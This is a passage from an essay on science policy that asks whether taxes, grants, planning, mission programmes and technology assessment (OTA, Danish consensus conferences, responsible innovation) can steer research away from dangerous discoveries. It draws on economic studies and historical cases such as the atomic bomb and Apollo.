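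Drug trials may favour dying patients because those patients are more willing to try experimental drugs and because surgeons can often remove early cancers. Budish and his co-authors therefore looked at blood cancers, where regulators accept early signs such as blood counts as evidence that a drug works. Trials for these cancers can be short even if patients live a long time, and the bias against long-lived patients largely disappeared. The bias was also stronger in privately funded trials than in public ones. Both results make patent law a fairly convincing explanation, although the researchers can't observe the drugs that companies never invented, and short-sighted managers could produce the same pattern.

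### Paying scientists to change topic

Public grants can support research that has no market. Their effects are hard to measure because good proposals are more likely to get the money, but rules at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) make some decisions nearly random. Committees rank applications within a scientific field, and separate institutes, most of them devoted to particular diseases, then fund those assigned to them until their budgets run out. An application on cancer may therefore get a grant when an equally good one on diabetes does not.

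In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and colleagues used these near-accidents to study grants from 1980 to 2005. They found that an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. Their method traces grants to patents through scientific papers, so it misses what companies learn by hiring scientists or talking to them.

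About half of the extra patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was for. This is good for public health, but it makes it harder to control where research leads. If a grant for one disease often helps people working on another, a funder can't be confident that money for harmless research will have only harmless results.

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers measured how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. The NIH sometimes sets aside money for a topic and invites applications. Myers used software to compare the text of each invitation with scientists' earlier work, then looked at who applied. Scientists were much less likely to apply if the topic was far from their earlier work, and it took a large increase in the expected grant to make up for even a small change of direction.

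The targeted grants did attract more productive scientists, which may have more than covered the extra cost. A weakness of this evidence is that scientists can apply for a grant without changing direction. Some applicants may have described their existing work in the funder's preferred words, in which case redirecting scientists is even more expensive than it looks.

These costs make it harder to draw researchers into a protective field or out of a dangerous one. A virologist, for example, might need a great deal of money to leave virology for plant genetics. Funders may have more success with students, who haven't yet specialised, but the established researchers would then stay in their field until they retire.

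### How much of the money becomes research?

Even if a subsidy goes to the right people, it may not buy much more work from them. Most research spending goes to salaries, and it takes years to train a scientist. When a government suddenly spends more, employers compete for the same scientists and drive up their salaries.

We can work out how much of the money this absorbs. Let *e* be the elasticity of supply, which here means the percentage increase in the amount of research people are willing to do when their pay rises by 1 per cent. Total spending is pay multiplied by the amount of research, so for small changes the two percentage increases add up:

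- Pay rises by 1 per cent.
- Research rises by *e* per cent.
- Spending rises by (1 + *e*) per cent.

The share of the extra spending that becomes extra research is therefore *e*/(1 + *e*). If *e* is 0.5, the share is one third, so a 3 per cent larger budget buys 1 per cent more research and raises pay by 2 per cent. If *e* is 2, the share is two thirds.

At the same elasticity, a large budget increase adds proportionally less research than a small one. If *e* stays at 0.5 and the budget doubles, research rises by 26 per cent and pay by 59 per cent, since 1.26 × 1.59 is about 2.

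In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee compared changes in American federal research spending with the pay of scientists and engineers in household surveys since the late 1960s. Their pay rose when spending rose, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whom defence programmes employ in large numbers. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high because they ignore this rise in pay.

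If he is right, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the extra spending became research, an elasticity of about 2 to 3. The loss is serious but smaller than in the one-third example. His evidence comes from changes in national spending, so anything else that raised scientists' pay during a defence build-up would distort his estimate. In *The impact of R&D policies*, a review of about twenty years of studies, Fornaro (2026) describes similar evidence from several countries, where subsidies raised research spending more than research employment.

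The elasticity also depends on the time span and how narrow the field is. Over twenty years, universities can train more scientists. A small field can recruit from neighbouring fields more easily than a whole country can recruit from abroad, though Myers's results suggest that getting scientists to move even between neighbouring fields is expensive.

When subsidies raise scientists' pay, employers who get no subsidy also have to pay more, so they hire fewer scientists, as Goolsbee noted. Generous funding for vaccines could therefore steer research away from dangerous projects by making biologists more expensive to hire, even if no biologist cares which project is safer. But this would do little to stop a government determined to build a weapon.

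### How reliable are these estimates?

The direction of the effect is fairly secure. Grubb, Drummond and colleagues (2021), in *Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems*, reviewed more than 200 papers and found that higher energy prices, carbon prices and policies that build markets increased patenting in all but a few specific cases. However, they included only published papers in English, and studies that find no effect may be harder to publish.

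Results for research subsidies are more mixed. Fornaro concludes that subsidies and tax credits increase companies' own research spending, but their effects on patents and productivity are less certain. In one earlier survey in his review, only about 60 per cent of studies found that spending increased, while the rest found either no clear effect or that public money had replaced private money. After allowing for publication bias, a separate analysis of 52 studies found that public money didn't displace private research, but increased it only weakly. Several Finnish studies found that grants had no significant effect on productivity, even when companies spent more on research and hired more people to do it.

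Patents are also an imperfect measure of invention. Popp notes that most have little commercial value and that companies patent new products more readily than new processes. He also describes an exercise in which Bruns and Kalthaus used the methods of 51 papers to count solar patents in 306 ways. The largest count was 243 times the smallest. When they repeated two well-known studies with the different counts, the estimated effects of the policies kept the same direction but varied in size.

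Patents are an even worse measure of dangerous research, because military laboratories keep their results secret and university biologists may publish without patenting anything. The elasticities mostly describe commercial inventors, who probably respond more to market prices than governments and curious academics do, though governments and academics may respond more to budgets and grants.

### A smaller effort can still succeed

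Research in the less profitable field continued in all of these cases. Car companies kept patenting combustion engines when fuel was expensive, and drug companies still ran thousands of trials for early cancers. People can also reverse a shift. Dugoua and Moscona (2025), in *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, point to the large fall in American clean-technology innovation in the 2010s, after the boom of the previous decade.

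A rough calculation shows how much pressure it would take to come close to stopping a field. Suppose that the amount of research changes with its financial return at a constant elasticity:

| Elasticity | Similar to the estimate for | Fall in returns needed to halve research | Fall needed to cut it by 90 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | Drugs, in Dubois and colleagues | 94 per cent | 99.99 per cent |
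| 0.5 | Clean electricity, in Dugoua and Gerarden | 75 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 1 | Clean cars, in Aghion and colleagues | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 4 | Drugs, in Acemoglu and Linn | 16 per cent | 44 per cent |

These figures are illustrative. The energy studies measured responses to fuel prices, not to inventors' profits, and all the studies examined much smaller changes than those in the last column. Research that depends on an expensive machine might stop once its budget could no longer cover running the machine, but some research might always continue if one person can do it cheaply, because the people who stay longest are likely to be those who care least about money.

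Still, most of the estimates are at or below 1, which makes a 90 per cent cut look very hard to achieve through prices alone. A more realistic policy might halve the returns. At an elasticity of 0.5, that would reduce research by 29 per cent. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of a dangerous discovery would fall from 2 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. The average wait would lengthen from 50 years to about 71, but the chance of the discovery within a century would fall only from 87 to 76 per cent.

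Those 21 extra years would be most valuable if a vaccine or another defence was on the way. But about 70 per cent of the research would continue, and a single success may be enough to produce a black ball.

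## Can basic science be planned?

Taxes and subsidies change what research pays, but scientists still choose their own problems. A government could go further and plan the research itself, deciding which problems matter most and organising scientists to solve them. If it could also predict where each line of work would lead, it could keep scientists away from dangerous discoveries. In the 1930s British scientists began a long argument about whether anyone can plan basic research this way, since it aims at understanding rather than a product.

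### Bernal's case for planning

The best-known advocate of planning was J. D. Bernal, a communist physicist who used X-rays to study crystals. Bernal (1938) argued in his essay *The Social Function of Science* that hunger, war and most disease persisted because of outdated political and economic systems, since the technical means to end them already existed. He thought a well-funded scientific effort might also remove other evils, such as the need for unpleasant work. He expanded the essay into a book of the same name in 1939.

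Bernal thought science made possible the "conscious control of the whole of social life", and that capitalism stood in the way. He described science as a kind of communism that already worked, in which people collaborate willingly and "Not orders, but advice, determine action". He also expected science to keep producing "unpredictable radical changes" in technology. He claimed that a society can plan research by choosing the problems and paying the researchers, even though it can't predict the results.

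The war made planning look practical. At a conference in London in January 1943, Bernal said that wartime organisation had taught scientists to work rapidly and effectively for the first time. Speakers also praised Soviet planning, which turned out to be a bad example. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics, won Stalin's support, and in 1948 had the subject suppressed throughout the Soviet Union. Bernal defended Lysenko. A government that can direct science towards useful problems may also be able to impose a false theory on it.

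Planning didn't require socialism, however. The New York Review of Books credits Bernal with foreseeing in detail the administrative methods that most industrial countries had begun to use by the mid-1950s, although he assumed only a socialist government would choose them.

### Polanyi's jigsaw

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, considered the aim of guiding science towards public benefit "impossible and indeed nonsensical". In *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) he asks readers to imagine several helpers trying to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each takes an equal share of the pieces and works alone, they will get nowhere, because few pieces in any share fit together. Giving each helper a complete set is only slightly better. They will finish fastest if they all work on one puzzle, each "in sight of the others", so that whenever somebody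 fits a piece, everyone can look for the next step it makes possible.

A team can put together a jigsaw puzzle without anyone assigning the pieces. If one person did assign them, the team would be only as effective as that person. Polanyi thought scientists cooperate in the same way, by reading one another's published results and choosing problems that suit their own abilities. He called this mutual adjustment and compared it to a market, with publications guiding scientists as prices guide buyers and sellers.

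The jigsaw example is a good argument against having a central office choose every experiment, since no office knows what thousands of specialists know. But it assumes that the only aim is to finish quickly. Someone who fears a black ball may want one corner of the puzzle left empty, and central direction would be useful there if it brought progress to a standstill. A jigsaw also has only one picture, which fits Polanyi's belief that scientists were uncovering a "hidden system of things". In this respect his metaphor resembles Bostrom's urn, because people influence how soon they find each piece but not what is on it.

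Polanyi accepted that a society could stop research. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science," he wrote, "you cannot shape it." His example was the Soviet suppression of genetics. He also thought that funders should move money from exhausted fields to promising ones, as long as they followed scientists' opinion of which was which. A government that can close a branch of science or cut its funding has some control, if crude, over what people discover.

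Polanyi's evidence from British science is thin. In 1945 the committee that distributed government money to universities asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list neglected subjects. The society's specialist committees produced lists that Polanyi, who sat on the chemistry committee, found vague and trivial. A year later the society recommended seven new schools of research, and the universities seem to have taken little notice. Polanyi concluded that the Royal Society had shown that a central authority can't improve on scientists' own choices. But the episode mainly shows that universities can ignore recommendations from specialist committees that have no money to offer and no power over appointments.

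### Who could have predicted the bomb?

One piece of Polanyi's evidence comes from January 1945, when he and Bertrand Russell appeared on *The Brains Trust*, a BBC discussion programme. Somebody asked them about possible technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. Within a few months the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing its energy in accordance with Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*².

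The story is less impressive than it sounds. Thousands of people were building the bomb at the time and knew what it would do, but they were working in secret. Relativity is also an odd example, because its equation accounts for the energy of the explosion but helps little in designing a bomb. The designers needed to know how uranium and plutonium behave when neutrons hit them.

Polanyi has a better point about Einstein, who could not have taken the bomb into account when he started work on relativity around 1900. By Polanyi's count, physicists still had to make a dozen or more major discoveries before anyone could use the theory to build one. The bomb became easier to predict as those discoveries accumulated. In 1933 Szilard thought of a chain reaction but didn't know which element would sustain one. In 1939, within months of the discovery of fission, physicists in several countries were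 warning their governments that a bomb might be possible.

A planner in 1905 had no basis for restricting work on relativity, but by 1939 there was good reason to restrict research on uranium. A cautious government would want to know sooner, though 1939 was still six years before anyone had a bomb.

### Bush, Weinberg and Stokes

The United States had a similar debate about how to fund research. Vannevar Bush, an engineer, ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which organised civilian research during the war. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) describes his dispute with Harley Kilgore, a senator from West Virginia. Kilgore wanted a peacetime agency that would pay for basic and applied research on specific social and economic problems, spread the money widely, keep the patents in public ownership and answer to elected politicians. Bush's 1945 report, *Science,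 the Endless Frontier*, proposed an agency run by scientists that would fund the best people to do basic research on topics they chose. He expected this research to lead to useful technology.

Congress took five years to create the National Science Foundation, which was close to Bush's design but had a small budget. By then the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had taken over many wartime contracts. Most American research money therefore came from agencies with practical aims, even though Bush's report remained the official philosophy.

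In 1963 Alvin Weinberg, who directed the US government's nuclear laboratory at Oak Ridge, asked how a government should divide money between fields when it can't afford them all. He proposed two kinds of criteria. The first kind is whether a field is ready for progress and whether its scientists are competent. Experts within the field can judge this, but they are the wrong people to judge whether it deserves the money more than another field. The second kind is how much the work would contribute to technology, to neighbouring sciences and to society. By these standards he rated molecular biology highly and sending people into space poorly.

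Weinberg's criteria apply to risk as well. Virologists are the best judges of whether an experiment will work, but they have no special authority on whether the rest of the world should accept its dangers, and they have a stake in the answer.

The political scientist Donald Stokes challenged the division between basic and applied research in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997). He asked separately whether a project seeks fundamental understanding and whether it has a use in view. Niels Bohr sought only understanding when he studied the structure of the atom, while Thomas Edison sought only a use when he developed electric lighting. Louis Pasteur sought both, helping to found microbiology while trying to stop drinks from spoiling and animals from dying. Stokes called work like Pasteur's "use-inspired basic research".

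Pasteur's career is a good counterexample to Polanyi's claim that nobody can shape science. A funder who pays for research on spoiled wine influences which part of nature scientists will understand, without knowing what they will find there. For the same reason, the funder cannot be sure that the findings will be safe. The Australian researchers who accidentally made a deadly mousepox virus were doing use-inspired research, as Pasteur was.

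### Does freedom produce more discoveries?

Polanyi's argument implies that scientists who choose their own direction should discover more. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested this by comparing two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large charity, supports scientists for five years at a time and often renews its support. According to MIT News, it also urges them to take risks. Scientists who lose HHMI support get two more years of funding. Standard grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) last three to five years, pay for more specific aims and end at once if they aren't renewed.

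The study followed 73 scientists who joined the HHMI programme between 1993 and 1995, and compared their work up to 2006 with that of NIH-funded scientists who had been equally successful beforehand, most of whom had won prizes early in their careers. The HHMI scientists published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 per cent more papers that ranked among the most cited 1 per cent in their field. They also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had published before. The keywords on their papers changed more too, which suggests that they were exploring new topics.

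These scientists also had more money and the prestige of a famous institute, so Azoulay and colleagues can't attribute the whole difference to freedom. HHMI's selectors may also have noticed promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. Still, the scientists had more successes, more failures and more new topics, as one would expect if freedom encouraged exploration. Exploration would also make the results harder to predict, so a funder that insists on knowing where research will lead probably has to accept fewer important discoveries.

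Even experts find it hard to pick the projects that will matter. In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy describes a 2025 *Science* paper that he wrote with Azoulay, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat after politicians proposed cutting the NIH's budget by about 40 per cent. They used expert reviewers' scores to identify the bottom 40 per cent of NIH grants between 1980 and 2007, which a smaller agency would not have funded. Then they looked for these "at-risk" grants in the patents on new drugs.

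MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* reports the results for 557 drugs that American regulators approved between 2000 and 2023:

| Link between the drug's patents and NIH research | Drugs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cite at least one paper from any NIH grant | about 331 | 59.4 per cent |
| Cite at least one paper from an at-risk grant | about 286 | 51.4 per cent |
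| At least a quarter of their citations are to at-risk research | 65 | 11.7 per cent |
| Directly acknowledge an NIH grant | 40 | 7.1 per cent |
| Directly acknowledge an at-risk grant | 14 | 2.5 per cent |

The paper finds that over half of new drugs have patents citing at-risk research, but it doesn't claim that these drugs would not exist without that research. The figure is high partly because patents cite many papers. If a drug's patents cite four NIH papers, and each has a 40 per cent chance of coming from an at-risk grant, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one does. However, the study misses research that influenced a drug without being cited in its patents.

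The direct links are more informative about prediction. Of the 40 drugs whose patents acknowledge an NIH grant, 14 acknowledge an at-risk one. That is 35 per cent, not far below the 40 per cent we might expect if reviewers' scores were unrelated to which grants led to drugs. The numbers are small, and reviewers were judging scientific merit, not predicting drugs. But if experts can't easily predict which biology will lead to a medicine, we shouldn't expect them to be much better at predicting which will lead to a weapon.

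### What wartime contracts changed

Mission-oriented research, which is publicly funded and organised around a stated practical goal, has a stronger record when the basic science already exists. The largest American example is Bush's own wartime office, the OSRD, which signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities between 1940 and 1945, worth over $9 billion in 2022 money. The work included radar, mass-produced penicillin and early research on the atomic bomb. At the peak, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

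Gross and Sampat used the contracts to find out whether the effects lasted. They grouped American patents into "clusters" by county and type of technology, such as electronics in one county, and measured how many of each cluster's patents in the 1940s came from OSRD contracts. Before the war, clusters that later got a lot of OSRD money had grown at about the same rate as the rest. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than those that got none. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, electronics patents in 1960 were ten times their pre-war level.

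Most of this growth came not from the wartime contractors but from companies that started nearby or moved in, as Arthur's theory of increasing returns would predict. Further government research money in the same places doesn't account for it.

The contracts also seem to have shifted American invention as a whole towards electronics and communications. In the types of technology that the OSRD had funded most, patenting in the United States rose over 50 per cent more after the war than it did in Britain and France. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between counties, because the Cold War also gave Americans reasons to invest in electronics, and the war had damaged Britain and France much more.

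Bush used the success of his wartime office to argue for basic research, but Gross and Sampat point out that the office had mostly paid for applied work. Its record is therefore better evidence for mission-directed research than for the policy he recommended. It is also evidence that a few years of spending can redirect a country's inventors for decades. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to promote protective technologies, though such spending could also promote dangerous ones.

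### Mazzucato's moonshots

The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues in *Mission Economy* (2021) that governments should organise much more of their policy in this way. She thinks governments have usually only corrected market failures, when they could be creating markets by setting bold goals with deadlines and paying many organisations to try different solutions. Her model is the Apollo programme, which landed people on the moon in 1969. The European Union adopted five missions partly on her advice, including one to make 100 cities climate-neutral by 2030.

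Apollo achieved its goal, but that does not show that it made the economy more inventive. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) found that the programme had only modest economic effects. NASA, the American space agency, gave contracts to companies that were already good at the relevant technology, and these might have grown without the contracts. Kantor and Whalley therefore used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to list the technologies that space flight required. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already specialised in those technologies, and followed those industries from 1947 to 1992.

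Space industries in these counties grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to others, but neighbouring industries and counties had no measurable gains. Companies hired more workers and made more goods without becoming much more productive. Each dollar NASA spent raised local output by about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026) gives 60 to 80 cents as typical of government spending.

The 30-cent figure is fragile, since Kantor and Whalley put it at $1.60 in the 2023 draft of their paper. But in that draft they also concluded that space research was no better for the economy than ordinary spending, and there too they found no sign of new technology spreading to neighbouring companies. They warn in the draft that their method misses benefits outside manufacturing, in other countries, and from research at universities and NASA's own centres.

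The wartime OSRD and NASA may have had such different effects partly because they paid different people. The OSRD connected university scientists with manufacturers and military users in fields that were just beginning. In 1965 only 1.7 per cent of the people working for NASA were at universities, while 90 per cent were at private contractors. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that the space race had combined existing ideas and "just sped up" their development. Whalley added that the public should judge a mission by how much they value the goal itself.

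Other critics doubt that Apollo is a good model for anything except engineering. Richard Nelson asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) why a country that could reach the moon could not solve the problems of its poorest neighbourhoods. People disagreed about both the causes of those problems and the goal. *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2024), a collection edited by Magnus Henrekson, Christian Sandström and Mikael Stenkula, adds that companies learn to present whatever they already do as part of a mission, and that governments find failing missions hard to end.

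Cancer is a good test of these doubts. The American campaign against it shows that a government can fund the search for missing science but can't schedule the discoveries. In 1971 President Nixon called for "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" to cure cancer. The physics of rockets had been well understood when Kennedy promised a moon landing, but in 1971 nobody knew how a normal cell becomes a cancer cell. American death rates from cancer kept rising for another twenty years. The campaign still paid for a great deal of basic biology, some of which eventually led to treatments.

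### The Genesis Mission

The newest large American mission is meant to speed up science in general. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, described there as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Under the order, the Department of Energy must connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models on the data, and use the models to design and run experiments. The department says it aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

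In February 2026 the department published a list of 26 challenges, including building nuclear power stations faster, developing fusion power and finding new materials. In March it offered $293 million to teams working on them. The order also asked the department to try to demonstrate a working system on at least one challenge within 270 days, or by August 2026.

Those grants are too recent to have produced much. The overall aim will be hard to evaluate even later, because there is no agreed way to measure the productivity of science, whereas everyone could see whether astronauts had landed on the moon. The 26 challenges are easier to judge. Many resemble Apollo in that much of the basic science already exists and the goal is to apply it sooner.

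The Manhattan Project built one thing, but a system that speeds up research in general would also speed up discoveries that nobody had asked for. The order requires the department to vet outside users and protect sensitive data, which gives officials some control over who can use the system but less help in predicting what a trusted user will find.

### Between a discovery and a weapon

If planners can't predict discoveries, they can't reliably avoid dangerous ones, and to that extent Polanyi's argument supports Bostrom's urn metaphor. But their judgement doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose that research consists of 100 lines of work, which together carry a 2 per cent yearly chance of a dangerous discovery, and that a government closes the ten that look riskiest. If its judgement is no better than random selection, the yearly risk falls to 1.8 per cent, and the risk over a century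 falls only from 87 to 84 per cent. If the ten lines carry half the danger, the yearly risk falls to 1 per cent and the risk over a century to 63 per cent.

The jigsaw analogy also suggests that scientists can slow a dangerous line of work after it has started by withholding results. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite would work as a moderator in a reactor. German physicists measured impure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. But secrecy can also alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

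Governments have more control over what happens after a discovery than over the discovery itself. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928. Although the discovery was public, hardly anyone received penicillin as a medicine until the early 1940s, when a team at Oxford purified it and the American government paid companies to make it in bulk for the war. Missions can also lapse. Nobody has walked on the moon since 1972, though the knowledge of how to get there is public. A weapon that requires the same kind of effort also won't be built until somebody pays for it, and a government can delay it by refusing to fund the work or by agreeing with its rivals that none of them will.

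This kind of control depends on a long and expensive step between the discovery and the weapon. Nuclear weapons required one, but Bostrom's easy nukes would require almost none. Some discoveries in biology are closer to easy nukes than to the Manhattan Project. The Australian researchers, for example, learned how deadly their mousepox virus was only after they had made it.

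## Has technology assessment changed what gets built?

Governments can't control what follows a discovery unless they know what the new technology will do. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, meant to inform decisions about it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained that it often fails because, while a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, control "has become costly and slow".

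The first half of Collingridge's dilemma is hard to escape because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, many effects appear only once people have put a technology into products, sold it widely and built it into their economy. The second half resembles Hughes's momentum and Arthur's lock-in.

The ignorance is sometimes avoidable, though. When American companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, public health experts warned almost at once that it might poison people. But a single scientist, Robert Kehoe, dominated research on lead for decades. Genus and Stirling report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge saw this kind of dominance as a general obstacle to finding mistakes.

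### Keeping decisions reversible

Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. He advised people to choose technologies they could correct cheaply if the choice turned out to be wrong. Such technologies tend to come in small units, take little time to build, have low fixed costs and leave alternatives open.

Suppose a country expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new electricity. One large power station would cost £1 billion. Ten small ones would cost £120 million each, or £1.2 billion in total, but the government could order them one at a time. If the forecast is right, the small stations cost £200 million more. If demand is only half the forecast, the government can stop after five and spend £600 million, which is £400 million less than the large station would cost. The small stations therefore have the lower expected cost if the chance of demand being half the forecast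 is more than one in three.

Planners may never find out that their forecast was wrong. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in which planners build generous capacity in case demand for electricity grows, consumers use more electricity because there is plenty of it, and the planners conclude that their forecast was right.

Collingridge's advice works well for power stations, but it relies on people surviving their mistakes and learning from them, and they may not survive their first mistake with a black ball. Genus and Stirling report that he thought people should avoid decisions they can't take in small steps. That would rule out a technology like easy nukes if anyone recognised it in time.

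### An office for Congress

The United States Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) traces the idea to Emilio Daddario, a congressman who wanted an early warning of technology's side effects, especially on the environment. Critics suspected him of wanting to regulate industry and called the idea "technology arrestment". The economist Larry Ruff told Daddario's committee that nobody could work out all the effects of even past technologies, and that charging polluters a fee would be better.

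Daddario answered that he only wanted Congress to have better information. Many of his colleagues wanted this too, because most of their technical advice came from the president's agencies. The office that Congress created therefore had no power to stop or change anything.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes an office whose board had six senators and six representatives, half of them from each party. Only the board, the director or the chair of a congressional committee could start a study. The office had at most 143 permanent staff and hired outside experts for much of the work. It produced about 750 publications. According to Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, a full assessment took 18 months on average. Assessments set out the options and their likely effects, and left the choice to Congress.

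The Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), its last, reprints a tribute in which the chairman of its board said that the office had taken part in debates on major laws such as the Clean Air Act, and that one study of climate change had helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. The tribute is sympathetic, was written as the office was closing, and mostly concerns what Congress discussed. The chairman also mentioned that the office had reissued its 1975 report on tanker safety in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Congress had therefore had this information for about 14 years before the accident, but it required new tankers to have double hulls only after the spill gave it a reason to act.

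### The polygraph study

The influence of a study of the polygraph, or lie detector, is easier to trace. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test many more federal employees, to find out who had leaked secrets and to screen people for sensitive jobs. Employees who refused could be punished. The chairman and the senior Republican of the House Committee on Government Operations asked for the study, which the Office of Technology Assessment published in 1983 as *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*.

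OTA reviewed the existing research and found some evidence that polygraphs did better than chance in criminal investigations, but no adequate evidence that they worked for screening. Screening is harder because very few of the people tested are guilty. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 employees are spies and that the test is right 90 per cent of the time. It will flag 9 of the spies and 999 innocent people.

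The House Committee on Government Operations gave the study its own section in a report on the administration's plans. Early in 1984 the administration suspended the main parts of those plans, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors.

OTA doesn't deserve all the credit, because the same plan would have made many officials submit their writings to a censor for the rest of their lives, which angered journalists and former officials. The 1988 law also exempted the government, which still uses polygraphs. By 1983 people had been using polygraphs for about sixty years, so the study influenced how people used the technology, not whether anyone built it.

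### Why Congress closed the office

In 1994 the Republicans won control of the House of Representatives after promising to cut spending. Graves and Schuman explain that the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted to abolish one of Congress's own agencies so that he would have the moral authority to cut the president's. Few members would miss the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), because it received less than 1 per cent of the money Congress spent on itself and mostly served committees. A witness from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Congress that OTA did "good work and useful work" but should be abolished. Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

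Some members also complained that reports arrived after Congress had made its decision, or repeated the work of other agencies. Republicans resented OTA's criticism of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In 1984 an OTA paper by the physicist Ashton Carter concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too unlikely to serve as a basis for national policy. Graves and Schuman think this resentment mattered much less than the symbolism of the cut.

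The fact that nobody built the shield is poor evidence of OTA's influence. Congress kept funding the research for years after Carter's paper, and if he was right about the engineering, the shield would have failed whether or not he wrote about it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, has since taken over some of OTA's work. The Congressional Research Service counts 16 technology assessments by GAO between 2002 and April 2020. In 2019 GAO created a larger science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 people to as many as 140. It has since assessed subjects such as the environmental effects of generative AI. Like OTA, GAO can only advise. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

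### What Denmark decided

OTA relied mainly on experts. *Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad* contrasts this approach with one based on public deliberation, of which Denmark became the best-known example. In the late 1980s the Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, developed the consensus conference, in which about fifteen citizens with no special knowledge of a technology spend a couple of weekends learning about it. They then question experts in public and write a report they can all accept. *Consensus Conferences* explains that the board tried to hold each conference a few months before parliament had to deal with the issue.

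The Danish parliament acted soon after some conferences. After a 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture, it decided not to fund work on animals in a gene technology research programme. After a 1989 conference on irradiating food to preserve it, parliament opposed the practice for everything except dry spices, and Denmark has kept to this policy.

Politicians may already have been moving towards these decisions before the conferences. The European Union's common list of foods that may be irradiated also has just one entry, for dried herbs, spices and vegetable seasonings, although most member countries never held a consensus conference on the subject. The 1987 decision is a better candidate for an effect of a conference, because a parliament withheld money from a particular line of research. But it affected one programme in a small country, while laboratories elsewhere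 went on modifying animals.

In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish parliament about the conferences. He concluded that public participation should support existing decision-making and shouldn't be expected to replace it. His evidence covers how politicians saw the conferences, so it can't show whether they would have voted differently without them.

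Even in Denmark, parliament didn't always take up what the public cared about. *Listened to, but not heard!* (2018) finds that parliamentary debates on genetically modified food left out some of the public's main concerns, especially the feeling that such food is unnatural. Despite its reputation, the original board was abolished in 2012 and became an independent foundation that has to earn its own income, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*.

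### Joining the designers

OTA and the Danish board both advised politicians, who often hear about a technology late. Constructive technology assessment, which Dutch researchers developed in the 1980s, instead brings users, critics and regulators together with the designers while the design is still open. Real-time assessment puts social scientists alongside scientists and engineers from the start of a project, so they can keep adjusting the work as they learn more. The International Association for Impact Assessment credits real-time assessment to a 2002 paper by David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz.

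Erik Fisher, a researcher in the same tradition, spent almost three years in an American engineering laboratory that was making carbon nanotubes. He regularly asked the engineers what they were deciding, why, and what else they could do. By his account, these conversations contributed to safer laboratory practices and a different choice of catalyst. This is influence on design at the stage when Collingridge thought changes were easiest. But Fisher had no reason to ask whether anyone should be making nanotubes, and the laboratory might not have let him in if it had expected that question.

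In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten combined these ideas into four requirements:

- Anticipation: researchers ask what could happen, including effects that nobody intends.
- Reflexivity: they and their funders examine their own assumptions and motives.
- Inclusion: people outside the project, including the public, have a say early on.
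- Responsiveness: the project has the "capacity to change shape or direction" in response.

The first three can influence debate without affecting the technology, so the framework depends on the fourth, responsiveness. Genus and Stirling complain that advocates of responsible innovation often discuss how to carry out a project that somebody has already chosen, and pay too little attention to who has the power to choose another. Responsiveness should include the possibility of stopping a project, and Stilgoe and his co-authors tested their ideas on one that could realistically have been stopped.

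### The SPICE balloon

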